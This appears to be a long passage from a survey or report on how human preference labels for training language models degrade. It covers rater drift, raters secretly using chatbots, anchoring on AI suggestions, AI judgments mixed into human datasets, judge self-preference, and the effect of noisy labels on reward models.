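A developer can change the labels even if the raters themselves don't change. Nie and colleagues describe revisions that Meta made to its rating questions and guidelines for this purpose. A new layout or response format may also change the labels unintentionally.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared two common feedback formats. Raters either scored single responses from 1 to 7 or chose the better of two responses, with "equal" as a third option. For 500 pairs, the researchers converted the scores into preferences by checking which response had scored higher. These preferences disagreed with the direct comparisons about 60% of the time.

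In most disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs with a winner in both. Ties were more common with scores (40.8%) than with direct comparisons (30.9%), so a developer who switched from scores to comparisons would see ties fall by about ten percentage points even if the raters and responses stayed the same.

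The 60% figure probably overstates the effect of the format, because people also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, with half credit when only one side chose "equal". Scored the same way, agreement between the two formats is about 63%.

Bansal and colleagues found better evidence that the format matters when they evaluated models. They trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by an AI system, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. People then judged the selected responses against those of a reference model. When people compared responses directly, selection by the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, while selection by the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people gave scores,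 the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A developer who changed the format between two evaluations could easily mistake the effect of that change for a difference between the models.

### Changes in who does the work

New raters can differ from the ones they replace even when a developer recruits them in the same way. For *What's Mine becomes Yours*, Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024) recruited people through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, to find paraphrases in news interviews. Recruits took a training session with two comprehension checks and two attention checks. For the first set of interviews, the researchers trained people on six days in June 2023. Later recruits took longer to finish the training and were less likely to pass the checks.

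Wegmann and colleagues could not explain the change, and for later sets they recruited everyone at once. Perhaps the most practised participants take new studies first, leaving the remaining places to less experienced people. The finding shows that a pool of raters can change even when the recruitment procedure stays the same, but it comes from one task over a few days, so it does not show that pools generally get worse.

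The researchers expect little effect on their released labels because they excluded people who failed the checks. Screening reduces the problem but may not remove it. For example, a test might pass 90% of careful applicants and 30% of careless ones. If 80% of applicants are careful, 92% of those who pass are careful. If only half of applicants are careful, 75% of those who pass are. The overall pass rate also falls from 78% to 60%, which a developer can notice before any of the new raters produce a label.

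Turnover can also increase drift. The novice drama judges drifted more than the experts, and the new English markers initially differed more from the expert panel than the experienced ones did. A company that keeps adding raters, as Meta did for Llama 2, always has some whose standards are not yet stable.

### Telling drift from a change in what people want

Coyne's account implies that the raters' role determines whether a shift in public taste makes the new labels right or wrong. Either way, a developer needs to know where the change came from.

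Ratings of new responses can't establish whether raters' standards have changed, partly because comparisons get harder as models improve. Statistical models of rater severity have a similar problem. Uto's model assumes that the quality of the work follows the same distribution throughout. If it were applied unchanged to ratings of an improving language model, it would tend to attribute the higher ratings of better responses to growing leniency, unless raters had judged some of the same responses in both the earlier and later periods.

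A more informative approach is to have current raters rejudge pairs of responses from the start of the campaign. New recruits from the same population as the original raters judge the same pairs, using the original instructions and screen.

| What has changed | Current raters' choices on old pairs | New recruits' choices on old pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's responses | As before | As before |
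| The raters' standards, through doing the work | Different | As before |
| What the population wants | Different | Different |

The recruits may differ from the original raters for other reasons, as the Prolific study suggests, so a developer would need to match the two groups closely. The test also requires many labels to detect a small shift. At the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, detecting a shift from 50% to 53% takes about 4,350 independent judgments per group, while detecting a shift from 50% to 62% takes fewer than 300.

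A developer can test particular causes with experiments. If it suspects that a change to the rating screen has affected raters' choices, it can assign the old and new versions at random and compare the results. If it suspects that raters have widened their idea of a bad response because bad responses have become rarer, it can give a random half of the raters the earlier, higher share of bad responses. The reversed dot experiment suggests that this group's standard should move back towards the old one, and a real change in public taste would not explain that shift.

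Even a clear result in the second row of the table would not prove that the current raters are wrong, because they may have learned to notice errors that newcomers miss, just as the English markers became more accurate with practice. To check, a developer could show experienced raters their old and new choices without saying which is which, and ask them to choose again and explain why. The change is probably learning if they mostly defend the new choices by pointing to faults they had overlooked, and probably drift if they return to the old choices once they have to explain themselves.

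## Raters who use AI to do the work

A rater's choices can also change because a chatbot has started making them. Some raters paste their tasks into ChatGPT or a similar system and submit its answer as their own, so the developer doesn't know which labels came from a person. Others see AI output that their employer has put on the rating screen, such as a suggested label, a critique of each response or a summary of a long conversation. The developer can then record what each rater saw, but may overestimate how independent the rater's judgment was.

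Employers have different rules about whether raters may use language models. Mercor, which hires contractors to train models for OpenAI and other developers, says its contracts prohibit those contractors from using language models to complete projects (quoted in Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes looser rules for people who checked preference pairs at Skywork AI. Those raters could consult search engines and language models, as long as they made the final judgment and didn't rely entirely on a model. To check code, they had to get a model to run it. Liu and colleagues still call the result "human annotation", so two datasets that both count as human can contain very different amounts of machine judgment.

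### Why raters turn to chatbots

Crowd workers usually earn a fixed fee per task, so working faster raises their hourly pay. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid $1 for a summary that they expected to take about four minutes, or $15 an hour. In their follow-up study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, workers who admitted using a language model spent 21.9% less time on the task than those who didn't. At a fixed fee, that saving raises hourly pay by 28% (1 / 0.781 = 1.28). Keen chatbot users may work faster anyway, which could explain some of the difference.

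Raters also have motives other than money. One contractor who lost a job on an OpenAI project told Cox about needing "a little boost" and feeling "no joy in the work". The boredom that makes some raters stop reading may also lead raters to use a chatbot.

### Two studies of written summaries

The best-known estimates of hidden AI use date from 2023. Veselovsky and colleagues chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a language model. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to condense abstracts from a medical journal to about 100 words, and collected 46 summaries from 44 workers around 1 June 2023.

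General-purpose detectors worked poorly on these texts. GPTZero, for example, detected only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own classifier on summaries that people had written for a 2019 study and 320 that ChatGPT had written from the same abstracts. It correctly classified about 99% of examples it had not seen.

The classifier estimated the probability that a machine had written each new summary. Of the 46 summaries, 21 (46%) scored above 50% and 15 (33%) scored above 98%. The published range of 33–46% reflects only the choice between these two cut-offs. Sampling error adds much more uncertainty, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two figures together run from 20% to 61%.

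Veselovsky and colleagues also logged keystrokes, which the classifier did not use. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human-written. Pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use, because many workers pasted passages from the original abstract. But 13 of the pasted summaries had little text in common with the abstract, and the classifier labelled 10 of those as machine-written.

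Four to six weeks later, the researchers gave the same kind of task to 161 workers on Prolific. Three methods of estimating prevalence from the classifier's output gave 33%, 35% and 35%. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries that contained pasted text and 9% of the rest.

They then tried to reduce AI use by randomly assigning 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the task. Some workers were asked directly not to use language models, some were asked indirectly, by being told to use their own words, and some were asked neither. The researchers also showed some workers the abstract as an image and disabled copying and pasting for others. Estimated AI use was 27.6% among workers with no request or obstacle, and 15.9% among those who got the direct request and saw the abstract as an image. The indirect request made almost no difference.

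Preventing workers from pasting makes them less likely to use a chatbot, but it also removes evidence, because a worwho retypes the chatbot's answer leaves no pasting record. Asking workers afterwards doesn't make up for this, since only 11 of 31 workers whose submissions showed strong signs of AI use admitted it.

The machine-written summaries were more alike than the human ones, scoring 45.6% against 27.1% on a measure of similarity. They also kept more of the abstract's important keywords (40.1% against 31.2%), and earlier research had found that keyword retention closely tracks people's judgments of quality. If a third of a workforce switched from writing summaries to pasting them from a chatbot, average keyword retention would rise from 31.2% to about 34.2%, and a developer who monitored only that figure would conclude that the workers were improving.

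These numbers are a historical baseline. The study predicts that its estimates will soon be out of date, and tools that read the screen or work inside the browser have since made copying and pasting unnecessary.

### What researchers have noticed since

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had run crowdsourcing studies that collected free-text answers, 44 had observed AI-generated responses in their data.

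The 44% is a share of researchers, so it can't be compared with the 33–46% of summaries on Mechanical Turk. A researcher counts once whether one worker used a chatbot or every worker did. The true share of affected studies could well be higher, because some researchers never looked. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had observed AI use. They may be better at spotting it, or may have run more studies where it could occur.

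Researchers mostly relied on weak signs of AI use. Of the 44, 28 mentioned a writing style typical of AI and 28 mentioned unusually fast completion. Only nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI. Most had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions, usually warnings or attention checks. After finding suspect answers, 25 excluded at least some of them, while six kept such answers in the data without special treatment. (Respondents could give more than one answer.) A dataset's users would not know about those answers unless the researchers disclosed them.

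Nine of the 155 researchers also said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey. Velutharambath and colleagues had not told them to avoid it.

### Reports from commercial labelling

Companies that supply raters presumably know more than academic researchers do about raters using AI to do the work, but they have not published how often it happens. The public evidence comes from journalists, leaked documents and contractors who speak anonymously.

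*The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises a 2025 report by the business magazine *Inc.* on internal documents from Scale AI, a large supplier of training data. The documents concern a programme that was meant to employ experts to train Google's models, and cover a period between March 2023 and April 2024. They describe a flood of "spam", which included gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Supervisors were advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting AI-written text. Former workers said that it was almost impossible to catch all the spammers and that some who were caught came back by disguising their location.

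Scale AI replied that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The documents are good evidence that contractors submitted AI-written material, but they don't establish how much of the spam came from chatbots or ended up in Google's training data.

By early July 2026, *New Scientist* had published an investigation into the same practice. It found that many people paid to train advanced models were using chatbots to do their tasks, according to *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an article on an Albanian technology site. Users of a web forum quoted parts of the investigation in a discussion started by Infrapink. One worker, given the name Alice, felt no guilt about using ChatGPT and said that only the "sloppiest" users get caught, because anyone else tells the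 chatbot to avoid the usual signs. Another, Bob, used AI illicitly at Outlier, a training platform owned by Scale AI, and was then promoted to a job that involved catching others. He looked for chatbots in screenshots that monitoring software took at random intervals. He also said that managers wavered between tolerating AI use and banning it.

Cox's September 2026 report for the news site 404 Media draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors on OpenAI projects. One contractor said colleagues used AI and lost their jobs for it "all the time". Contractors who review other people's work are instructed not to use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. They are told to judge the overall pattern, and not to tell a suspected rater what raised the suspicion. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

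Dismissals are a poor guide to how many raters use AI to do the work. According to an internal document, some projects have more than ten thousand workers, so a hundred dismissals would be less than 1% of the workforce, even though they would seem like a lot to a colleague. If Alice is right that only careless users get caught, the number of raters using AI could be many times the number dismissed.

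### From summaries to choices between two responses

Most of this evidence concerns written text. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often raters use AI to choose between two model responses. The closest evidence is a Mercor spokeswoman's remark to the *Wall Street Journal* that some contractors had been caught using AI to rate AI outputs, though the remark included no number. Tangermann relays it in *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*.

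The figures for summaries could easily overstate AI use in preference labeling. A chatbot saves a lot of effort when the task is to write 100 words, but less when it is to click on one of two answers. Raters who want to avoid reading can also guess, which is quicker than asking a chatbot. Another contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst response on purpose.

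The figures could also be too low. Where an employer checks accuracy, guessing between two responses is risky because about half the guesses will be wrong. A chatbot gets most clear cases right, so accuracy checks could push some raters towards AI, although nobody has tested this. A click also lacks the telltale phrases and punctuation that can reveal AI-written text, but reviewers can still look at how quickly the rater worked, at screenshots, or at statistical traces of copied choices.

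Many commercial tasks combine choices with writing. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. A rater might choose honestly and ask a chatbot only to write the critique, perhaps because writing in English is slow for them. Another might let the chatbot do everything and then rewrite the critique by hand. A machine-written critique is therefore a good reason to examine the accompanying rating, but it doesn't prove that a machine made the choice.

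Raters who guess weaken the careful raters' preferences in the training data, whereas raters who copy a chatbot's answers add the chatbot's preferences. Suppose careful raters prefer the longer response in 55% of pairs, and a popular chatbot prefers it in 70%. If a fifth of labels come from raters who guess, longer responses win 54% of comparisons. If that fifth comes from the chatbot instead, they win 58%. Raters who copy from the same chatbot will also tend to agree with one another, so their labels may look unusually reliable.

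### Suggestions that the employer supplies

Employers have good reasons to offer raters AI help. A critique can point out a factual error deep in a long response, and a suggested label might save time. The main risk is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer a person sees. An anchored rater reads the material and sincerely agrees with the suggestion, but would have chosen differently without it.

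Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers from Prolific. The workers read excerpts from community discussions in New York and Boston and marked the themes in each, such as vaccine hesitancy or street violence. Five workers labelled each excerpt without help. Other groups of five saw labels suggested by a language model, shown as plain text, as text naming AI as the source, or as highlighted options on the form.

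The suggestions did not save time. On the New York excerpts, workers took an average of 54 seconds each without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. Part of the increase may come from an extra question asking them to rate the suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions reported understanding the task better, and in the New York experiments they felt more confident in their answers.

Workers adopted the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. When the researchers evaluated language models against the assisted labels, the models' measured performance also rose significantly. This can happen without any improvement in the model. Suppose unaided workers match a model's labels 60% of the time. If they accept its suggestions unread in 30% of cases, the match rises to 72% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6).

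Ordinary checks did not reveal the influence. Each worker answered two questions that tested basic understanding. Overall, 11.6% of the answers were wrong, and this share did not differ significantly between workers with and without help. But Schroeder and colleagues had picked these questions because nearly all of an earlier group of workers agreed on the answers. People are least likely to need a suggestion when the answer is obvious, so such questions can't show how much they rely on suggestions when the answer is less clear.

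The experiment also can't show how often workers followed wrong suggestions, since many of the excerpts had several defensible labels. Anchoring seems likely when raters choose between two responses instead of marking themes, especially if the responses are close, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

### When help improves the labels

AI suggestions can make labels better. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project in which people marked what a piece of text reveals about its speaker, for example that the speaker is male, female or vegetarian. In routine work on more than 10,000 items, the labels people applied were usually right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels. But people also missed many labels, and recall, the share of correct labels they found, was often around 0.5. The language model caught some of these omissions, including one in an Italian speaker's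 complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

Those recall figures make the original work look worse than it was, because they cover only a subset chosen for its disagreements, where missed labels are bound to be common. The reference labels came from an expert who used refined guidelines and was also studying the model's errors, so some of the apparent omissions may reflect the changed rules or the model's influence on the expert. The vegetarian example is still a clear human mistake, and tired people probably make many like it.

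Even good suggestions do some harm when several raters see the same ones. Suppose raters working alone choose correctly 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. An AI system suggests the correct answer 85% of the time. Raters adopt its suggestion without thinking in 60% of cases, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise judge for themselves.

| | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
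|---|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 75.0% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| With suggestions | 81.0% | 85.9% | 86.7% |

When raters see an AI system's suggestions, each rater becomes more accurate, but the majority vote of five raters becomes less accurate. The majority outvotes most mistakes when raters work without suggestions, but five raters who see suggestions tend to make the AI system's mistakes together, so adding more raters barely helps. Collecting one label per pair doesn't avoid the problem, since the reward model learns these shared mistakes too.

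Accuracy would be higher if raters could tell good suggestions from bad ones. If they adopted 60% of correct suggestions but only 20% of wrong ones, one rater would be right 85.5% of the time and the majority of five 94.5%. Whether assistance helps therefore depends heavily on how often raters follow wrong suggestions, so the lack of measurements of this rate on preference data is a serious gap.

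A developer can limit anchoring by asking raters for their judgment before showing them the AI output. *WhoSaidIt* used this order, which preserves both the rater's independent label and any later correction. This order gives up the chance to save time, but the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues found no time saving.

If raters need to see the AI output first, for example because a critique explains a difficult proof, the developer can withhold it on a random share of tasks and compare raters' choices with and without it. The developer can also plant a few wrong suggestions on pairs with a known better response. Suppose raters choose the worse response in 25% of such pairs when they see no suggestion, and in 70% when the suggestion is wrong. Some of that 70% would have been wrong anyway, so the share who followed the bad advice is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 60%. The developer would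 have to keep these labels out of the training data and plant so few wrong suggestions that raters don't learn to distrust the good ones.

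## Model-made judgments mixed into human preference data

AI judgments can enter a preference dataset even when every rater works honestly. A developer may merge human labels with an AI system's rankings, reuse a public dataset without checking who labelled it, or let an AI system decide which human labels to keep. *Contamination* is the presence of AI judgments in data that a developer treats as human. A dataset openly labelled by AI is not contaminated, but it can contaminate other datasets if someone copies its labels into them without recording that an AI made them.

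### When AI feedback is a reasonable choice

Developers often train on AI judgments deliberately. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares the responses instead of a human rater, and the rest of the process stays the same. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes an early assistant whose reward model learned from AI judgments of harmlessness and human judgments of helpfulness. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue, at much lower cost.

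A developer who knowingly uses AI feedback can have people label some of the same pairs, measure where the two sets of labels differ, and use the AI labels only where they are good enough. The developer can't do this without a record of which labels came from a machine.

Language models and people label preference data differently. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset and compared their labels with those from language models. The models' choices of the better response correlated moderately with the students', but the two groups agreed little on how much better it was. The models also tended to agree with one another more than the students did, so mixing in their labels could inflate a dataset's agreement figures, as can happen when annotators copy from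 a chatbot. Some of the students' disagreement was intended, since the instructions let them interpret "quality" in their own way.

Whether human or synthetic labels are more useful may change during training. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated figure to stand, walk and run over ten rounds of feedback. After the first round, human labels produced better movement than synthetic ones on all three tasks. After the last round, synthetic labels produced better movement, apparently because people struggled to compare movements that were all nearly right. But the synthetic labels had an advantage, because they came from the same hand-written scoring formula that the researchers used to grade the finished movements. A language model that judges text has no such advantage, so synthetic labels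 may not overtake human ones when training chatbots.

### How much mixing reverses a preference

Suppose humans prefer response A to response B with probability 0.7, and a judging model prefers A with probability 0.2. If a share c of the labels is machine-made, the data show

P(A preferred to B) = 0.7 × (1 − c) + 0.2 × c = 0.7 − 0.5c

When a fifth of the labels are machine-made, the recorded preference for A falls from 70% to 60%, and it reverses once the machine-made share passes 40%. The fall to 60% already roughly halves A's lead in the reward model, from 0.85 points to 0.41 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Random errors would also pull the preference towards 50%, but they would reverse it only if more than half the labels were wrong.

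A smaller share of machine-made labels can reverse a weaker human preference. If only 55% of people prefer A and the model still picks A 20% of the time, the preference reverses once about 14% of the labels are machine-made. The share can also be low overall but high within one topic. Suppose 8% of a dataset's labels are machine-made, all of them on medical questions, which make up a sixth of the data. Nearly half the medical labels are then machine-made, enough to reverse the 70% human preference on those questions.

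Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that adding a few human comparisons to many AI labels does not generally correct the AI system's bias.

An AI filter can reverse a preference even when people made every remaining label. Suppose a developer discards human labels as probable mistakes whenever the judging model disagrees with them. If 70 of 100 labels favour A, and people and the model choose independently on these pairs, the filter might keep 20% of the labels for A and 80% of the 30 for B. That leaves 14 for A and 24 for B, so A wins only 37% of the remaining comparisons. The filter is useful if the discarded labels really are mistakes. The developer can check this by saving those labels and asking other people to judge a sample of the pairs without seeing the original label or the model's choice.

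### Judges that favour their own responses

How much AI labels distort a dataset depends on whether the judge model's errors are systematic. *Self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own responses, is a well-studied example. It matters for preference data when the judge or a closely related model generated some of the responses.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed that same answer, and all eight judges showed the bias. The comparison is between rankings of the same answer, so a model doesn't appear more biased because it writes better answers. However, the other judges were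 also AI systems, so the result doesn't establish which rankings physicians would have preferred.

A second experiment is closer to preference labelling. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open-weight models compared pairs of responses, giving 9,312 judgments. The paper measured bias by comparing how often a family's responses won when that family judged and when the other families did. Qwen's responses won 62.0% of comparisons when Qwen judged and 54.4% when the others did, while Yi's won 49.7% and 42.1%. All four families showed a bias toward their own responses, averaging 6.7 percentage points, and allowing for human judgments of quality did not reduce it. A simpler test, whether a judge picks its own family more often than it picks others, made Qwen appear strongly biased (16 points) and Yi not at all, but only because Qwen wrote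 better responses.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found self-preference even on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a response contains commas. The bias was considerably worse when judges compared two responses directly, as they do for preference labels. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

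Some apparent self-preference comes from uncertainty. A judge that got a question wrong may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer and checking whether the judge still picked it. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods exceeded this baseline. This excess was large for some models. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions, Gemma 2 9B was 23 percentage points more likely to pick its own inferior response than another model's.

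This is consistent with Ansari and colleagues' findings, because the two studies compare different things. A judge that shares the misconception behind its own answer will rank that answer higher than other judges do, but it may also accept another model's answer with the same mistake. Ansari and colleagues would count this as self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues would not. Either way, the judge's labels would reward the misconception.

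Hiding the author's name from a model judge is sensible but may not be enough. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference under blind judging in a task where models made selections instead of writing text. Judges gave a selection a higher score when told it was their own, regardless of who had made it. With written responses, style may bias a judge even when the name is hidden. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could more easily predict the wording of responses from their own model family, and that adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

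### What carries over from training on model-written text

A judge can also favour a model that learned from the judge's output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) called this *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of two small models on each set of answers. The large models then judged the small ones.

Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two judges' rates for that student. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, based on the small model Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6%. If the two judges' rates average 50%, that means about 62% from the student's own teacher and 38% from the other judge. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, however, the score was close to zero.

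Those students had learned to imitate whole responses. In another test, the student wrote both responses and the large models only chose between them, which is much closer to contaminated preference data. A preference label gives the student none of the judge's wording to copy, and the score fell to 5.2%, or about 53% against 47%.

The bias therefore seems to have the same direction in preference labels, but not the same size. Li and colleagues also found that leakage grew steadily with the share of model-written training text, with no clear safe threshold. That result also comes from imitation training, so the relationship could differ for preference labels. The same caution applies to *model collapse*, the loss of variety in models that train repeatedly on text from earlier models.

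### The loop across training rounds

A small bias can still grow if the model trained on mixed data supplies judgments for the next round. Pombal and colleagues warn of such a feedback loop, in which models score higher on their own evaluations without getting better at the task.

Whether the loop does harm depends on the judge. Suppose half the labels in each round are new ones from people, who prefer A 70% of the time, and half come from a model judge. If the first judge picks A 20% of the time, A is preferred in 45% of the combined labels. If each later judge reproduces the previous round's share, that share rises to 57.5% in the second round and gradually returns to 70%. Without new human labels, it would stay at 45%.

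A judge that always picks the response its training data favour will never pick A if those data prefer A only 45% of the time. The preference for A in the mixed data is then 35% in every later round.

Self-preference can also accumulate. Suppose B is written in the judge's own style, and each new judge is 6.7 percentage points less likely to prefer A than its training data implies, matching the average Awuni and colleagues measured. The recorded preference for A eventually settles at 0.7 − 0.067 × c / (1 − c).

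| Judge | Machine-made share | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the recorded preference | 50% | 45% | 57.5% | 64% | 70% |
| Always picks the recorded favourite | 50% | 45% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Adds a 6.7-point bias, starting from human preferences | 80% | 65% | 60% | 57% | 43% |

In the last row, the preference reverses in the seventh round, although no single judge changed it by much. With a machine-made share of 50%, it would settle at 63% instead of reversing. These are illustrations, and a real judge's bias would vary with the responses, but they show why a developer needs some labels known to come from people in every round.

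### The UltraFeedback scoring error

UltraFeedback is a large public dataset in which GPT-4 scored and criticised other models' responses. Developers used it to train open chat models, including Zephyr and Tulu. The scores were openly AI-generated, but they contained an error that people found only by reading the examples.

Staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the examples by score and noticed bad responses at the top. GPT-4's written critiques of these responses were highly negative, yet their overall scores were 10, the maximum. The staff found hundreds of such cases, reported the bug, and soon narrowed it down to about 2,000 problematic examples.

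While working on a fix, Argilla built a new version that ignored the overall score and instead averaged GPT-4's separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. The preferred response changed in about half of cases. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, attributes a change of nearly this size to the scoring bug. Most of it must instead come from the new scoring rule, because 2,000 faulty examples would be only about 3% of the 63,600 rows that Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo* lists for Argilla's version.

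Argilla then trained a model called Notus with Zephyr's recipe, changing only the preference data. Notus scored 7.30 on the chat test MT-Bench, and Zephyr scored 7.34. On AlpacaEval, Notus had a win rate of 91.4% and Zephyr had 90.6%. The scores were so close that nobody would have noticed from these benchmarks that half the labels had changed.

Copies of UltraFeedback also show how a dataset's origin can get lost. One later version removed prompts that overlapped with a truthfulness test, and another kept more of the rejected responses. Someone then converted that version to the format of a contest on predicting human preferences and published it on Kaggle as *LLM Human Preference Data*. The description still identifies GPT-4 as the judge, but anyone who merged the rows with the contest's data without keeping the description would have mixed unmarked model judgments into a human dataset.

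### What a record of origin should contain

Argilla could confirm the UltraFeedback error because the dataset kept GPT-4's critiques next to its scores. Many developers train on a simpler version of the dataset. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that this version reduces four ratings to one chosen and one rejected response. A developer with only that version could not have traced the error.

Each label needs a record of where the judgment came from and what happened to it afterwards, in addition to the rater's identity, the time and the instruction version.

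| Record | What it should include | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Person, AI system, or person who saw AI suggestions; for an AI system, the exact version and prompt | Measuring the machine-made share |
| Response authors | The model and version behind each response | Checking for self-preference |
| Original judgment | Scores, ties and written reasons | Repeating or correcting the conversion to a pair |
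| Source | Dataset, version and earlier copies | Tracing a fault through every derived dataset |
| Filtering | The rule or model that kept the label, with discarded labels stored separately | Measuring and undoing the filter's effect |
| Evidence of origin | A vendor's statement, a supervised session, or "unknown" | Separating verified human labels from assumed ones |

Argilla's software distilabel can already store several of these records with each row, including the judging model, the models that wrote the responses, the ratings and the reasons for them. The last record in the table is harder to fill in, because a vendor may report in good faith that a label is human when the rater secretly used a chatbot.

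Some methods for correcting AI bias depend on these records. Xia and colleagues estimate the bias from pairs that have both a human and an AI label, and adjust for differences in which models wrote the responses. For image generators, *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports better results from a similar correction than from using synthetic labels uncorrected, even with 100 human-labelled pairs out of 5,000. These corrections require that the labels recorded as human actually came from people. In the mixture example, if a fifth of the supposedly human sample were machine-made, the correction would recover a preference of 60% instead of 70%.

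## What bad labels do to the reward model, and why standard metrics miss it

A developer who suspects that labels have got worse will usually check the reward model's *pairwise accuracy* first. This is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response that raters chose. It is a poor guide to label quality because random errors mostly shrink the gaps between scores, while accuracy depends only on which score is higher. Systematic errors can also leave accuracy unchanged if the test labels have the same bias.

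### Random flips

Suppose a fault reverses each label with probability e, regardless of what the responses contain. If considered judgment prefers response A with probability p, the share of labels that favour A is

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, this gives 0.68. In the Bradley-Terry formula, A's lead in score is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so the lead falls from 1.39 points to 0.75. A still leads because the factor 1 − 2e is positive while e is below 50%, which keeps p′ on the same side of 50% as p.

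| Labels flipped | Close pair: share for A (lead) | Clear pair: share for A (lead) | Very clear pair: share for A (lead) | Labels needed to rank a close pair, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% (0.20) | 80% (1.39) | 95% (2.94) | 1 |
| 10% | 54% (0.16) | 74% (1.05) | 86% (1.82) | 1.6 |
| 20% | 53% (0.12) | 68% (0.75) | 77% (1.21) | 2.8 |
| 30% | 52% (0.08) | 62% (0.49) | 68% (0.75) | 6.3 |
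| 40% | 51% (0.04) | 56% (0.24) | 59% (0.36) | 25 |

The order stays the same in every row, so a reward model with unlimited data would lose no accuracy. With limited data it gets some close pairs wrong, because the number of labels needed to rank them grows as 1 / (1 − 2e)². *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from noise-free ones. Performance followed the same trend as without noise, though less tightly, and the paper suggests that the noise would average out with more comparisons.

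Smaller gaps between scores can still slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a language model improves slowly when the reward model gives similar scores to the responses it is likely to write, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores. Halving every gap cuts the variance to a quarter, which raises the bound by about 60%.

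Developers commonly rescale the scores before training, but this doesn't fully undo the shrinkage, because the shrinkage isn't uniform. At a flip rate of 20%, the close pair in the table keeps 60% of its lead and the very clear pair keeps only 41%. Rescaling also magnifies any sampling error in the reward model.

### Errors that favour one kind of response

Now suppose that raters who judge carefully prefer a short response to a long one 60% of the time. Raters who skim wrongly choose the long response in a fifth of those cases, and never make the opposite mistake. The short response then wins 48% of the labels, so the reward model learns to rank the long one higher, although only 12% of the labels are wrong. If 12% of the labels were wrong at random instead, the short response would still win 57.6%. More data would not help, as with the mixture of human and machine-made labels.

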